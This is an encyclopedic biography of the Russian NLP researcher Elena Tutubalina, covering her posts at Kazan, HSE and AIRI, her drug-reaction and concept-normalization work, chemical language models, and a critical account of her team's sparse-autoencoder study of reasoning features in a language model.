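# Elena Tutubalina: from biomedical text mining to the study of language models

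## Career: Kazan, HSE University and AIRI

Elena Viktorovna Tutubalina is a Russian computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to process human language. She is a professor at HSE University and leads a research group at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI), both in Moscow. For most of her career she has built datasets and programs for finding drug reactions and medical concepts in text. Since 2025 she has also co-authored papers on what happens inside large language models and how far researchers can trust the tools they use to study it. She has done nearly all of this work with collaborators.

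Tutubalina's record is of interest because she started in medical text mining, where people usually mark the right answers in the texts by hand and a program is then scored against them. Researchers who study the inside of a language model mostly have no such answers to check against. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text, and can then classify documents, extract facts from them or write text. As it processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these numbers, but it is hard to work out what they stand for because they come without labels.

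### Kazan and the two Russian doctorates

Tutubalina took a degree at Kazan Federal University in 2012 and became a Candidate of Sciences there in 2016. The university says she did her doctoral studies at its Higher Institute of Information Technology and Intelligent Systems, and lists her post there as senior researcher.

The earliest article listed under *Tutubalina, Elena Viktorovna* in Math-Net.Ru, an index of Russian journals, is a 2015 article that she wrote alone on mining text for usability problems and failures in consumer products. By 2018 she and I. S. Alimova were comparing neural networks that classify adverse drug reactions, which are harmful or unwanted effects of a medicine taken as intended. Although the subjects differ, both tasks require a program to find passages in ordinary writing that report a problem.

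Russia has two research degrees where Britain and the United States have one. The first, Candidate of Sciences, is the Russian PhD. According to a note on Tutubalina's HSE University staff profile, *Elena Tutubalina*, it sits at the same level of the international classification of education as other doctorates and allows its holder to rise as far as associate professor. The second, Doctor of Sciences, is a higher doctorate earned later with a further dissertation. Its closest Western equivalent is the German habilitation, which is why her biography on the conference-video site Underline, *Elena Tutubalina*, calls her "Dr. habil."

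Tutubalina received her degree of Doctor from HSE University, not from Kazan. She defended her dissertation, "Models and methods for automatic processing of unstructured data in the biomedical field," on 7 November 2023, according to HSE's *Congratulations to Elena Tutubalina on being awarded the degree of Doctor*. An older copy of her HSE profile, *Elena Tutubalina*, names HSE as the awarding institution. The current profile omits this degree and has only the entries for 2012 and 2016.

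### HSE University

According to HSE University, Tutubalina joined in 2020. One copy of her HSE profile, *Elena Tutubalina*, gives 2025 instead, but the university's list of her publications starts with three papers from 2020, which favours the earlier date. The older copy of the profile lists her as a research fellow at the Laboratory for Models and Methods of Computational Pragmatics. She is now a senior research fellow there and a professor at the School of Data Analysis and Artificial Intelligence, both within the Faculty of Computer Science.

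HSE University's list of Tutubalina's papers from 2020 to 2024 covers a wider range of subjects than her dissertation title suggests. Besides the medical work, it includes a recommender system, a study of automatic sports summaries in Russian, a paper on mining strategic planning documents and a large collection of tweets about COVID-19. *Vote'n'Rank* (2023), a joint paper also on the list, offers eight ways to rank language systems by combining their results on many tests. Instead of averaging the scores, as is usual, it draws on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many voters' preferences into one decision, and treats the tests somewhat like voters and the systems like candidates. Tutubalina contributed to this work on whether scores mean what people take them to mean well before she worked on model internals.

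Some of this breadth comes from a third group of colleagues, at PDMI RAS, the St Petersburg department of the Steklov Mathematical Institute. An undated staff list for the department's joint work with Samsung includes her as a researcher in a laboratory under Sergey Nikolenko. The recommender paper RecVAE (2020) has five authors, all of whom are on the list, and she and Nikolenko were still publishing together in 2023.

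### AIRI

AIRI is a non-profit research institute whose chief executive is the mathematician Ivan Oseledets. It counts 2024 as its fourth year and, according to its website, has 266 employees in 36 research groups. Its researchers produced 146 publications in 2023 and 236 in 2024. The number at conferences in the top two tiers of a common ranking rose from 38 to 91.

Tutubalina heads AIRI's "Domain-specific NLP" group, which works on language processing for specialist fields. She had joined AIRI by 2023. The institute's Russian-language annual report for that year, *Годовой отчёт*, lists her as a scientific consultant and one of three heads of NLP groups. The English-language *Annual report* for 2024 lists her as a principal research scientist in charge of the same group.

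Tutubalina is credited on two of the results that AIRI put forward in 2024, both concerning chemistry. The first is AMORE, a test for language models that read molecules as strings of characters. Chemists can write the same molecule as several different strings. The team gave a model the original string and a rewritten one, then measured how close the model's internal representations of the two were. They should be close, since the molecule has not changed. The test needs no extra training and works on models of different kinds. The team of six published it as *Lost in Translation: Chemical Language Models and the Misunderstanding of Molecule Structures*, and the title indicates that the models did poorly. AMORE examined what a model's internal representations track a year before her later interpretability papers, though it is not interpretability research in the same sense.

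GOLF, the other result, trains a neural network to find the three-dimensional shape of a molecule with the lowest energy. The training data come from slow quantum-mechanical calculations, so GOLF runs these only where the network goes wrong. The network proposes a change of shape, and a faster approximate method checks whether the energy fell. If it did, the search continues. If not, GOLF runs the slow calculation on the last shape and adds the result to the training data. According to AIRI, this reduces the data needed by a factor of 50. Tutubalina is one of ten authors, and AIRI's description does not specify her contribution.

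AIRI has close ties to Sber, the technology group around Russia's largest bank. *Sberbank Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025*, published by the Russian AI industry alliance Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта, describes the institute as Sber's research partner and credits the two with 440 papers in 2025. AIRI researchers and the company SberMedAI built a medical assistant for the SberHealth app on top of GigaChat, Sber's language model. AIRI's 2023 report jointly credits its three NLP groups, including Tutubalina's, with a method for estimating the uncertainty of a model's predictions, which became part of a diagnostic system that Sber AI Lab was developing for clinics in Moscow.

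On 23 August 2024 the US government put AIRI on its main sanctions list, which generally bars Americans from doing business with those on it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *As Russia Feels Effects of Multilateral Sanctions Campaign, Treasury Takes Further Action* (2024) announced sanctions on nearly 400 people and organisations in Russia and abroad. It lists AIRI under its legal name, Autonomous Non Profit Organization Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists, matches to the institute's website and tax number. The legal ground was that AIRI operates in Russia's technology sector. The Treasury explained that the institute does AI research and "has developed neural networks related to unmanned vehicles", but didn't specify which networks. AIRI has published related work, including a method for detecting objects with laser scanners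 that it recommends for self-driving transport and warehouses. The entry doesn't mention language research or name any individual scientist.

Oseledets played down the effect in an October 2026 interview with Sklyuev (2026), *Иван Оселедец*, published in the partner section of the newspaper *Vedomosti*. He said there was no isolation, though the restrictions went against the ideals of science and often got in the way of work. He suggested that Russians set up their own venues where others are closed to them, and invite foreign colleagues. The figures on publishing support him, since nearly half of the 440 papers from Sber and AIRI in 2025 came out in leading international journals and proceedings, although that count comes from Sber's side. Access to computing power, however, is limited. Asked how to make up for this, he pointed to small models and systems of several cooperating agents.

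### Other affiliations

Underline describes Tutubalina as "NLP Lead" at both AIRI and Sber AI. Some of her papers also list an affiliation with the centre for trusted AI at ISP RAS, the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Her link with the institute dates back to at least 2015, when its *Proceedings* published the article on product failures. The *Proceedings* later published two papers on drug reactions, and AIRI named the institute among its new partners in 2024.

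The drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine hosts the code for one of Tutubalina's papers in its public repository. This could reflect either a job there or a collaboration, but her profiles at HSE, Kazan and Underline don't list a post at the company. A 2026 paper lists her affiliations as "AXXX" and HSE. It is unclear what AXXX stands for, and her profiles don't mention it.

### Competitions, editorial work and talks

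Much of her standing in the field comes from organising shared tasks. A shared task is a public competition in which the organisers release a dataset, teams run their systems on it, and everyone gets a score by the same rule. The rule is very often F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the fraction of a system's finds that are right, and recall is the fraction of the right items that it found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

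$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If 200 tweets in a collection report a drug reaction and a system flags 100 tweets, 80 of them correctly, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.4. The ordinary average would be 0.6, but F1 is about 0.53 because it is the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower number. A system therefore cannot get a good F1 score by flagging everything, or by flagging only the few cases it is almost certain to get right.

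Kazan Federal University credits her with helping to organise the following competitions, five of which ran at Dialogue, a Russian conference on computational linguistics.

| Year | Shared task | What the systems had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | SentiRuEval | Judge whether opinions in Russian text are favourable |
| 2020 | RuREBus | Find entities, and the relations between them, in e-government documents |
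| 2020 and 2021 | SMM4H (Social Media Mining for Health) | Detect adverse drug reactions in tweets |
| 2021 | RuSimpleSentEval | Rewrite Russian sentences in simpler form |
| 2021 | AI Journey Challenge | Handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, in one network |
| 2022 | RuNNE | Find names inside other names, as "Kazan" sits inside "Kazan Federal University" |
| 2022 | RuATD | Tell machine-written text from human writing |

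In 2020 she helped run SMM4H and also competed in it, co-authoring the Kazan team's paper. Doing both is fairly common in this small field.

She also sits on the editorial board of the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics*, which has published her work, and reviews for leading conferences such as ACL and AAAI. She has led several projects funded by the Russian Science Foundation and the Russian Foundation for Basic Research, and she co-edited the 2020 and 2021 proceedings of AIST, a conference on the analysis of images, social networks and texts. The Kazan page puts her number of Scopus-indexed publications at 78, and the later Underline biography puts it at 103.

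Her talks are technical. In February 2021 she presented RuREBus at the OpenTalks.AI conference. The slides, *RuREBus-2020 Shared Task* (Ivanin, Artemova et al., 2021), were by a team of seven that included her. Underline hosts eleven presentations of papers she wrote or co-authored. Seven are about medical text, one is about chemical language models, and the other three are about ranking systems, extracting facts from open text, and symbolism in advertising images. None of the titles refers to AI risk or interpretability, and her published profiles include no opinion of hers on either subject. Her Underline biography lists her interests as natural language processing, model generalisation, biomedical text mining and chemical language models.

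## Finding drug reactions and medical concepts in text

Regulators approve medicines based on clinical trials, which are usually too small to catch rare harms. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 participants has only about a one in four chance of including a single case. After approval, regulators rely on reports from doctors and patients, many of whom never send any. But patients do describe their medicines, unprompted, in online reviews and tweets. A tweet can give a safety team an early reason to investigate a drug, though it can't establish that the drug caused a symptom. Finding such tweets among millions of others requires software.

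### From a tweet to a medical term

Someone taking the antidepressant sertraline might tweet, "Week two on sertraline and I'm staring at the ceiling till 4am again." Sleeplessness is a known side effect of the drug.

A program first has to decide whether a tweet reports a drug reaction, and most tweets don't. In 2019 the organisers of SMM4H, the competitions on health-related social media, gave teams 25,678 tweets to train on, of which only 2,377 reported a reaction (Miftahutdinov, Alimova and Tutubalina, 2019, *KFU NLP Team at SMM4H 2019 Tasks*). A program that always answered "no" would be right 91% of the time but find no reactions, so the organisers scored F1 on the positive tweets instead of accuracy. The program must also tell a side effect from the complaint that the drug was meant to treat. "Sertraline finally stopped me staring at the ceiling till 4am" reports a benefit, but a tweet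 reporting insomnia as a side effect could use nearly the same words.

Next, the program marks the words that describe the reaction. It labels "staring" as the beginning of a mention, "at the ceiling till 4am" as its continuation and every other word as outside. People disagree about where such phrases start and end, so SMM4H scored this step in two ways. Strict scoring accepts only the exact words, while relaxed scoring also accepts an overlap such as "staring at the ceiling".

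Finally, the program links the marked words to an entry in a standard vocabulary, in this case "Insomnia". Researchers call this entity linking or, in medicine, concept normalization. SMM4H used MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, as its vocabulary. This step makes it possible to count reports of the same reaction, because patients may describe it in many different ways.

Everyday wording makes linking the hardest of the three. The tweet shares no words with "insomnia", and "felt sick to my stomach", an example from the Kazan team, shares none with "nausea", so a program that compares spellings can't link either one. Akhtyamova (2017), in *Adverse Drug Extraction in Twitter Data Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, points to misspelt drug names such as "effexer" and to phrases like "ruined my life", which could mean almost any reaction. Training examples are also scarce.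 The 2019 training data had 1,828 marked phrases for 489 MedDRA terms, fewer than four per term on average, and the full dictionary has many thousands of terms.

### The Kazan team at SMM4H, 2019 to 2021

The team from Kazan Federal University built its systems on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in words blanked out of a text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of their own task. BERT models are tiny by current standards, and the scores below are of historical interest.

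In 2019 the classifier reached an F1 of 57.4%, against an average of 50.2% over 43 submissions. Its precision was 69% and its recall 49%, so it missed about half of the tweets that reported a reaction. To mark the words describing a reaction, the team trained ten copies of BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, and combined their outputs by voting, because results from single copies were unstable. That system came first of nine teams with an F1 of 65.8%. The end-to-end system, which took raw tweets and produced MedDRA terms, also came first, but with an F1 of only 43.2%. Miftahutdinov and colleagues conclude that it linked more than 80% of the extracted phrases correctly, but their own recall figures suggest fewer. Dividing end-to-end recall by extraction recall gives about 74% under strict scoring (42.7% divided by 57.6%) and about 66% under relaxed scoring.

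For the next year the team looked for training text closer to what patients write. General versions of BERT had learned from sources such as Wikipedia, and BioBERT from research papers. Miftahutdinov, Sakhovskiy and Tutubalina (2020), in *KFU NLP Team at SMM4H 2020 Tasks*, used a BERT further trained to fill in blanks in 5 million health-related reviews in English and Russian. Such pretraining needs no labels, so it can use very large amounts of text. The Russian part came from the Russian Drug Reaction Corpus, which Tutubalina, Alimova and colleagues (2020) had assembled from patients' feedback on medicines and health care.

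On the Russian tweets that the team used for development, the BERT model trained on reviews scored 0.41, compared with 0.32 for an ordinary multilingual BERT. An older, simpler network also reached 0.41 when its word representations came from health reviews, so the choice of text may have mattered more than the choice of network. Adding English tweets to the training data raised the Russian score to 0.50.

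The team also changed the linking step. Its 2019 system chose among the terms in its training data and could never produce any other. The new method turns phrases and terms into vectors (lists of numbers) and picks the term nearest to the phrase. It learns from triplets of a patient's phrase $m$, the correct term $c$ and a wrong term $n$, by reducing

$$\max\big(d(m,c) - d(m,n) + 1,\; 0\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two vectors. The expression reaches zero once the wrong term lies at least 1 further from the phrase than the correct one. On development data the new method did worse than the old classifier, with 37.2% of terms right against 44.9%. A combination that trusted the nearest term only when it was very close reached 45.2%, a small gain.

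In *KFU NLP Team at SMM4H 2021 Tasks*, Sakhovskiy, Miftahutdinov and Tutubalina (2021) gave the classifier chemical information as well as text. They looked up the drug that each tweet mentioned, wrote its molecule as a string of characters and ran the string through a chemical language model. Combining the result with the text raised F1 on English tweets from 0.58 to 0.61. On Russian tweets, the chemical information helped only when the training data also included English tweets, and F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.57. It isn't clear that chemistry explains the gains. Each drug has its own string, so the classifier may just have learned which drugs people complain about.

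| Year | Task | Team's F1 | Average F1 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Classify English tweets | 57.4% | 50.2% | not stated |
| 2019 | Mark the words | 65.8% | 53.8% | 1st of 9 |
| 2019 | End to end | 43.2% | 29.7% | 1st |
| 2020 | Classify English tweets | 58% | 46% | 2nd of 16 |
| 2020 | Classify Russian tweets | 51% | 43% | 2nd of 7 |
| 2020 | Mark the words | 75.5% | 56.4% | 1st |
| 2020 | End to end | 46.3% | 29.2% | 1st of 7 |
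| 2021 | Classify English tweets | 61% | 44% | 2nd |
| 2021 | Classify Russian tweets | 57% | 51% | 1st |
| 2021 | Mark the words | 40% | 42% | below average |
| 2021 | End to end | 29% | 22% | 1st |

Scores from different years are not comparable, because the organisers changed the tweets and the competing teams changed too. The team's end-to-end score fell from 46.3% to 29% in 2021, but the average score also fell. The team won the end-to-end task in every year shown in the table. It won in 2021 despite a below-average score at marking the words, and Sakhovskiy and colleagues attribute that win to the two-part linking method.

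### Fair tests for concept normalization

By 2020 the best linking systems scored between 91% and 96% on scientific abstracts and drug labels, but members of the Kazan team had reason to doubt such figures. In *Deep Neural Models for Medical Concept Normalization in User-Generated Texts*, Miftahutdinov and Tutubalina (2019) had split the same data into training and test sets both randomly and under a stricter rule that the test phrases had to differ from the training phrases. BERT's accuracy was 7.25% higher with the random split.

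Tutubalina, Kadurin and Miftahutdinov (2020), in *Fair Evaluation in Concept Normalization*, then examined six public test sets and found that about 80% of the test phrases were exact duplicates, either of phrases in the training and development data or of other test phrases. (The paper lists Tutubalina's affiliation as Insilico Medicine, a drug-discovery company.) Researchers routinely added the training phrases to the dictionary that a system searches, so a system could get many test phrases right just by looking them up.

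The three researchers deleted the duplicates and reran the tests. The average accuracy of BioSyn, the leading system of the time, fell from 91.8% to 76.7%. That of a baseline that only picks the dictionary name with the nearest BioBERT vector fell from 77.7% to 54.9%.

| Test set | Test phrases left | BioSyn before | BioSyn after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases in abstracts (NCBI) | 21% | 90.7% | 72.5% |
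| Diseases in abstracts (BC5CDR) | 15% | 93.5% | 74.1% |
| Chemicals in abstracts | 8% | 96.3% | 83.8% |
| Genes in abstracts | 33% | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| Reactions on drug labels | 24% | 95.6% | 83.2% |
| Reactions in tweets | 33% | 83.8% | 60.5% |

Tweets were the hardest kind of text before and after. They were also the hardest for systems trained on other kinds of text, which scored about 33 points lower on tweets than the system trained on tweets, though still above the baseline.

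The old and new scores measure accuracy on different kinds of text. The old ones are a fair guide to performance on familiar text, since common phrases recur in practice and a working system can legitimately look them up. The new ones show how well a system handles wording that is absent from its training data. The new test is still lenient, because most of the concepts in the refined tweet set (165 of 201) appear in the training data under other wordings. Tutubalina and colleagues proposed that future tests separate new wordings of known concepts from entirely new concepts.

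### BERGAMOT and the relations between concepts

Systems like BioSyn learn mainly from synonyms, usually taken from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). UMLS merges many medical vocabularies and gives each concept a single code, so "myocardial infarction" and its synonyms have the same code. It also records relations between concepts, for instance that one disease is a kind of another. Together they form a graph, with concepts as points and relations as lines between them.

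BERGAMOT, by Sakhovskiy, Semenova and colleagues (2024), uses both. A language model turns each name of a concept into a vector, and a graph neural network computes another vector for the same concept from its neighbours in the graph. Training pulls these two vectors together and pushes those of different concepts apart. A further training objective ties each small neighbourhood to a summary of the whole graph. The training is meant to transfer the graph's information to the language model, because a phrase in a patient's record does not come with a graph.

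The team tested BERGAMOT "zero-shot", without training it on labelled examples of linking. It set a new best result in 4 of the 5 languages in one multilingual test, Mantra, and 8 of the 10 in another, XL-BEL. Loukachevitch, Sakhovskiy and Tutubalina (2024) found further support for the approach in a Russian dataset of research abstracts, where models trained on the UMLS graph did best zero-shot when they could search Russian and English terms together.

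### Russian clinical records

Russian needs such help because the Russian part of UMLS has less than 2% of the English part's vocabulary. Russian also lacked labelled clinical text. For *RuCCoN*, Nesterov, Zubkova and colleagues (2022) took 160 documents from the medical histories of more than 60 patients at a children's hospital, and three medically trained annotators linked each mention of a disease, drug, symptom or body part to UMLS. They linked 16,028 mentions to 2,409 concepts. At least two annotators agreed in 78% of cases, and an expert settled most of the rest.

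The team applied the lesson about duplicates by releasing separate test sets for new wordings and new concepts. Training on RuCCoN raised the accuracy of SapBERT, a strong existing model, from 30.0% to 47.3% on new wordings of concepts it had seen in training, but only from 29.5% to 33.0% on new concepts. A medical expert reviewed 100 of the model's errors and found that 38 came from similar spelling, such as linking "concor", a heart medicine, to the Congo. Another 14 weren't really errors, because the model's answer was a full synonym or the annotators had made a mistake.

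RuCCoD, a later dataset, uses codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which clinics need for records and billing. Nesterov, Sakhovskiy and colleagues (2025) had medical experts code 3,500 written diagnoses. The task was hard even for the experts, whose agreement on exact codes was 50%, though agreement on broader disease groups reached 74% in a second batch. The best system in the main comparison, a BERT pipeline, scored an F1 of 0.525. A small language model in that comparison scored higher when it could look up the experts' coded phrases (0.480) than when it relied on the graph-trained BERGAMOT to search the official list of diagnoses (0.451).

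The team then used its coding model to relabel 865,539 appointments of 164,527 patients, working from the same written conclusions the physicians had coded. Next, the researchers trained two copies of a second model to predict the codes from the patient's earlier history, without the conclusion. They trained one copy on the physicians' codes and the other on the coding model's. On 494 appointments that experts had coded by hand, the copy trained on the coding model's codes reached a weighted F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the copy trained on the physicians' codes.

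The experts coded those 494 appointments by the same method as the RuCCoD records used to train the coding model. They listed every disease named in the conclusion, whereas a physician in a clinic may enter only the codes the visit requires. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a shared convention rather than better labels. The average number of codes per patient fits this reading, at 3 from physicians, 5 from the model and 4 in the test set. A test set coded by people with no part in RuCCoD would help separate the two explanations.

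The experiment compares two ways of coding physicians' diagnoses, since physicians wrote the conclusions that the model coded. It therefore supports a narrower claim than that of Nesterov and colleagues, who present the result as an improvement in diagnosis and a sign that physicians need AI assistance. The model also often wrongly replaced the code for a past heart attack with other codes, including the one for hypertensive heart disease in 29,639 cases, and prediction of past heart attacks got much worse.

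### Chemical language models

One thing can also have many names in chemistry. Chemists often write molecules as SMILES strings, in which letters stand for atoms. Ethanol can be CCO or OCC, depending on which end one starts from. Benzene can be c1ccccc1 or C1=CC=CC=C1, which shows the alternating bonds in its ring.

AMORE, the test that AIRI proposed in 2024, checks whether a model's internal representations of two spellings of the same molecule are close. Ganeeva, Sakhovskiy and colleagues (2024) applied it to models trained on molecules alone and to others trained on molecules and ordinary text. All scored significantly lower than models that take in the molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since a graph has no spelling to vary, but it shows what a representation unaffected by spelling would score. The team also tested MolT5 and Text+Chem T5, two models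 that describe molecules in words. Where their AMORE scores were lower, their descriptions matched the reference texts less well, so inconsistent internal representations seem to go along with worse output.

Training a chemical language model on many spellings of each molecule doesn't seem to be enough to make it robust to non-standard spellings. *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026) compares two models trained on about 12 million molecules. One was trained on the same standard spelling of each molecule in every pass through the data, and the other on a new spelling each time. The second was only slightly more robust.

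STEPS, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether models can answer questions that combine several pieces of chemical knowledge. For example, a question might ask for a property of a reaction's product, so the model has to work out the product first. Ganeeva, Khrabrov and colleagues (2025) found that leading chemical models performed significantly worse on such questions, and they call for models that go beyond pattern recognition. A drop alone would not prove that a model can't combine what it knows. If a model gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, independently, it will get both right only 64% of the time. A score well below 64% would suggest that the model has trouble combining the steps.

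## Searching for reasoning inside a language model

In March 2025 Tutubalina and six colleagues, all affiliated with AIRI, posted a paper about reasoning models, which were then new. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, often thousands of words, before it answers. The best-known examples were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The steps these models write are full of words like "wait" and "alternatively". The team looked for something inside the model that corresponds to these expressions of doubt and reconsideration. The version published at the AAAI conference is *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026).

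### The sparse autoencoder

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a new list of numbers for it, called activations. In the model the team studied, the list has 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means much, because it tends to respond to many unrelated things, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list.

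A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns such directions. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and each entry is called a feature. Galichin and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 features. For a list of activations $x$, their SAE computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature, which is zero or positive, and then rebuilds the list:

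$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the SAE to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without activating fewer features.

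The penalty is there because endless combinations of the 65,536 directions can produce the same 4,096 numbers, and most of them would mix thousands of features that mean nothing to a reader. Since a passage of text is usually about only a few things at once, researchers hope that a description with few active features will use one feature for each, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The team's SAE had about 85 active features per token on average, and its reconstructions explained 84.2% of the variance in the activations.

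The activations came from layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, about 60% of the way through. The model is a version of Meta's Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. The team trained the SAE on a billion tokens, half from chat conversations and half from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on maths, science, code and puzzles.

### ReasonScore

An SAE does not label its features, and nobody can read through all 65,536 of them. Annotators also cannot mark where a model reasons the way they had marked drug reactions in tweets, so the team used words as a proxy for reasoning.

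The researchers chose the words by comparing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems. They took the words whose frequency rose most, dropped those common in books generally, and picked ten of the rest by hand. Khamadeev and Galichin (2025) give "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as examples in their account for general readers, *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models*.

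ReasonScore measures how strongly a feature concentrates around the ten words. The team drew a window around each occurrence, from two tokens before the word to three after it, since a change of mind may begin before the word and continue past it. They then computed each feature's average activation inside the windows, as a share of the total for all features, and did the same for the rest of the text. In plain terms:

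$$\text{ReasonScore} = (\text{share near the words}) \times H^{0.7} - (\text{share elsewhere})$$

The factor $H$ is an entropy that measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. It is 1 for a feature that responds equally to all ten and 0 for a feature that responds to only one. A feature that responds equally to two of them has an $H$ of 0.30, which reduces the first term to 43% of its value. The factor therefore lowers the scores of features that detect a single word. But a feature that detected all ten words and nothing else would score very well, so a high score doesn't show whether a feature detects the vocabulary of reasoning or the process that produces it.

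The team computed the score over 10 million tokens of reasoning text and inspected the top 0.3% of features, 200 in all, by hand. A feature passed only if its concept was reliably present whenever it activated, it activated across varied reasoning tasks, and it raised or lowered the probability of output words that made sense for reasoning. They kept 46, which they described as matching uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the features based on answers generated with each one turned up and down, and only 5 of the 46 fell into a mixed "other" group.

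### Turning the features up

Steering tests whether a feature affects what the model writes. Researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations at every step as it generates an answer. Galichin and colleagues added it at twice the feature's highest strength in sample text. In one run, they asked the steered model to convert a point to polar coordinates, and it wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,500. The paper's title comes from a line near the end of that run, where the model wrote that it had "covered all the bases here".

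The team measured accuracy on the benchmarks AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition), MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The model answered every question four times, and the team scored the majority answer. The first three columns of figures show the accuracy for each feature, and the last three show the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens.

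| Feature turned up | AIME accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy | GPQA accuracy | AIME length | MATH-500 length | GPQA length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12.4 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11.1 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14.7 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14.1 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
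| 25953 | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 12.8 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| 46691 | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |

The largest gain, from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME, is a rise from 16 to 20 problems solved out of 30. With so few problems, the standard error of a single score is about 9 percentage points, so four extra problems are weak evidence. The score is also the best of several, which makes a lucky result more likely.

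The MATH-500 column has a different problem, because the team used that test to choose the features. It steered all 46 features on MATH-500, where 9 raised accuracy by at least half a point and 8 lowered it by between 2 and 4 points. It kept those 9 and added feature 3942, which shortened the answers with little loss of accuracy. Features picked for doing well on a test will tend to do well on the same test again. The team did not use AIME or GPQA to make that choice, and six of the seven features in the table improved accuracy on both. That is better evidence, but the table omits three of the ten chosen features, and all six gains are measured against the same unsteered scores. If those scores were low by chance, every feature would appear to help.

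The abstract reports a 2.2% gain in performance and 20.5% longer reasoning, but these figures come from different features. Feature 4395 raised the MATH-500 score by 2.2 points and lengthened the reasoning by about 5%, while feature 16778 lengthened it by 20.5% and raised the score by 0.8 points. Feature 61104 produced the best AIME score but shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks, so longer reasoning doesn't explain that result either.

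### The comparison with the base model

Galichin and colleagues also asked whether the features exist before a model learns to reason. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it processed ordinary web text. They then continued the training in stages, switching to the reasoning model, to reasoning text, or to both. They counted a feature as present if the new SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

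| What the SAE had trained on | Of the 200 candidates | Of the 46 kept by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 9% | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 17% | 4% |
| Both, with reasoning text introduced first | 78% | 60% |
| Both, with the reasoning model introduced first | 73% | 51% |

The team concludes that most of the features emerge only after a model's reasoning training. The jump is large, and the 4% figure is evidence against the simplest alternative, that any SAE would learn these features from DeepSeek-R1's text. But an SAE learns only the directions that help it rebuild the activations in its training data, so it can miss a direction that exists in the model. The SAE in the second row was trained on the reasoning model itself, which has the features by the team's own account, yet it contained none of the 46. The zeros in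 the table therefore can't prove that the base model lacks these features.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that it does. The researchers built a hybrid model by activating reasoning mechanisms in a base model at the right moments, and its reasoning resembled that of a model trained to reason. They infer that reasoning models use abilities that base models already have. Both results could be right if the training mostly adds signals for when to double-check or change course, and features like the 46 are among those signals.

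Galichin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They had not fully tested the window size or the exponent on the entropy, and the ten words may miss some kinds of reasoning. The 154 candidates they rejected for ambiguous activation patterns may also contribute to reasoning. The 0.7 threshold could miss a feature whose direction rotated during training, and the comparison can produce both false positives and false negatives. The team also toned down one claim. The March 2025 abstract of *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* offered "the first mechanistic account of reasoning in LLMs", while the AAAI abstract offers a first step towards a mechanistic understanding. The later paper still claims evidence of a causal link between the features and reasoning behaviour.

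### Words or reasoning?

Ma, Liang and colleagues argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026) that features found by methods of this kind mostly track the language of reasoning. Their theoretical argument concerns the sparsity penalty and would apply even to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that had learned all the right directions. Whether an SAE does better than a random baseline is a separate dispute.

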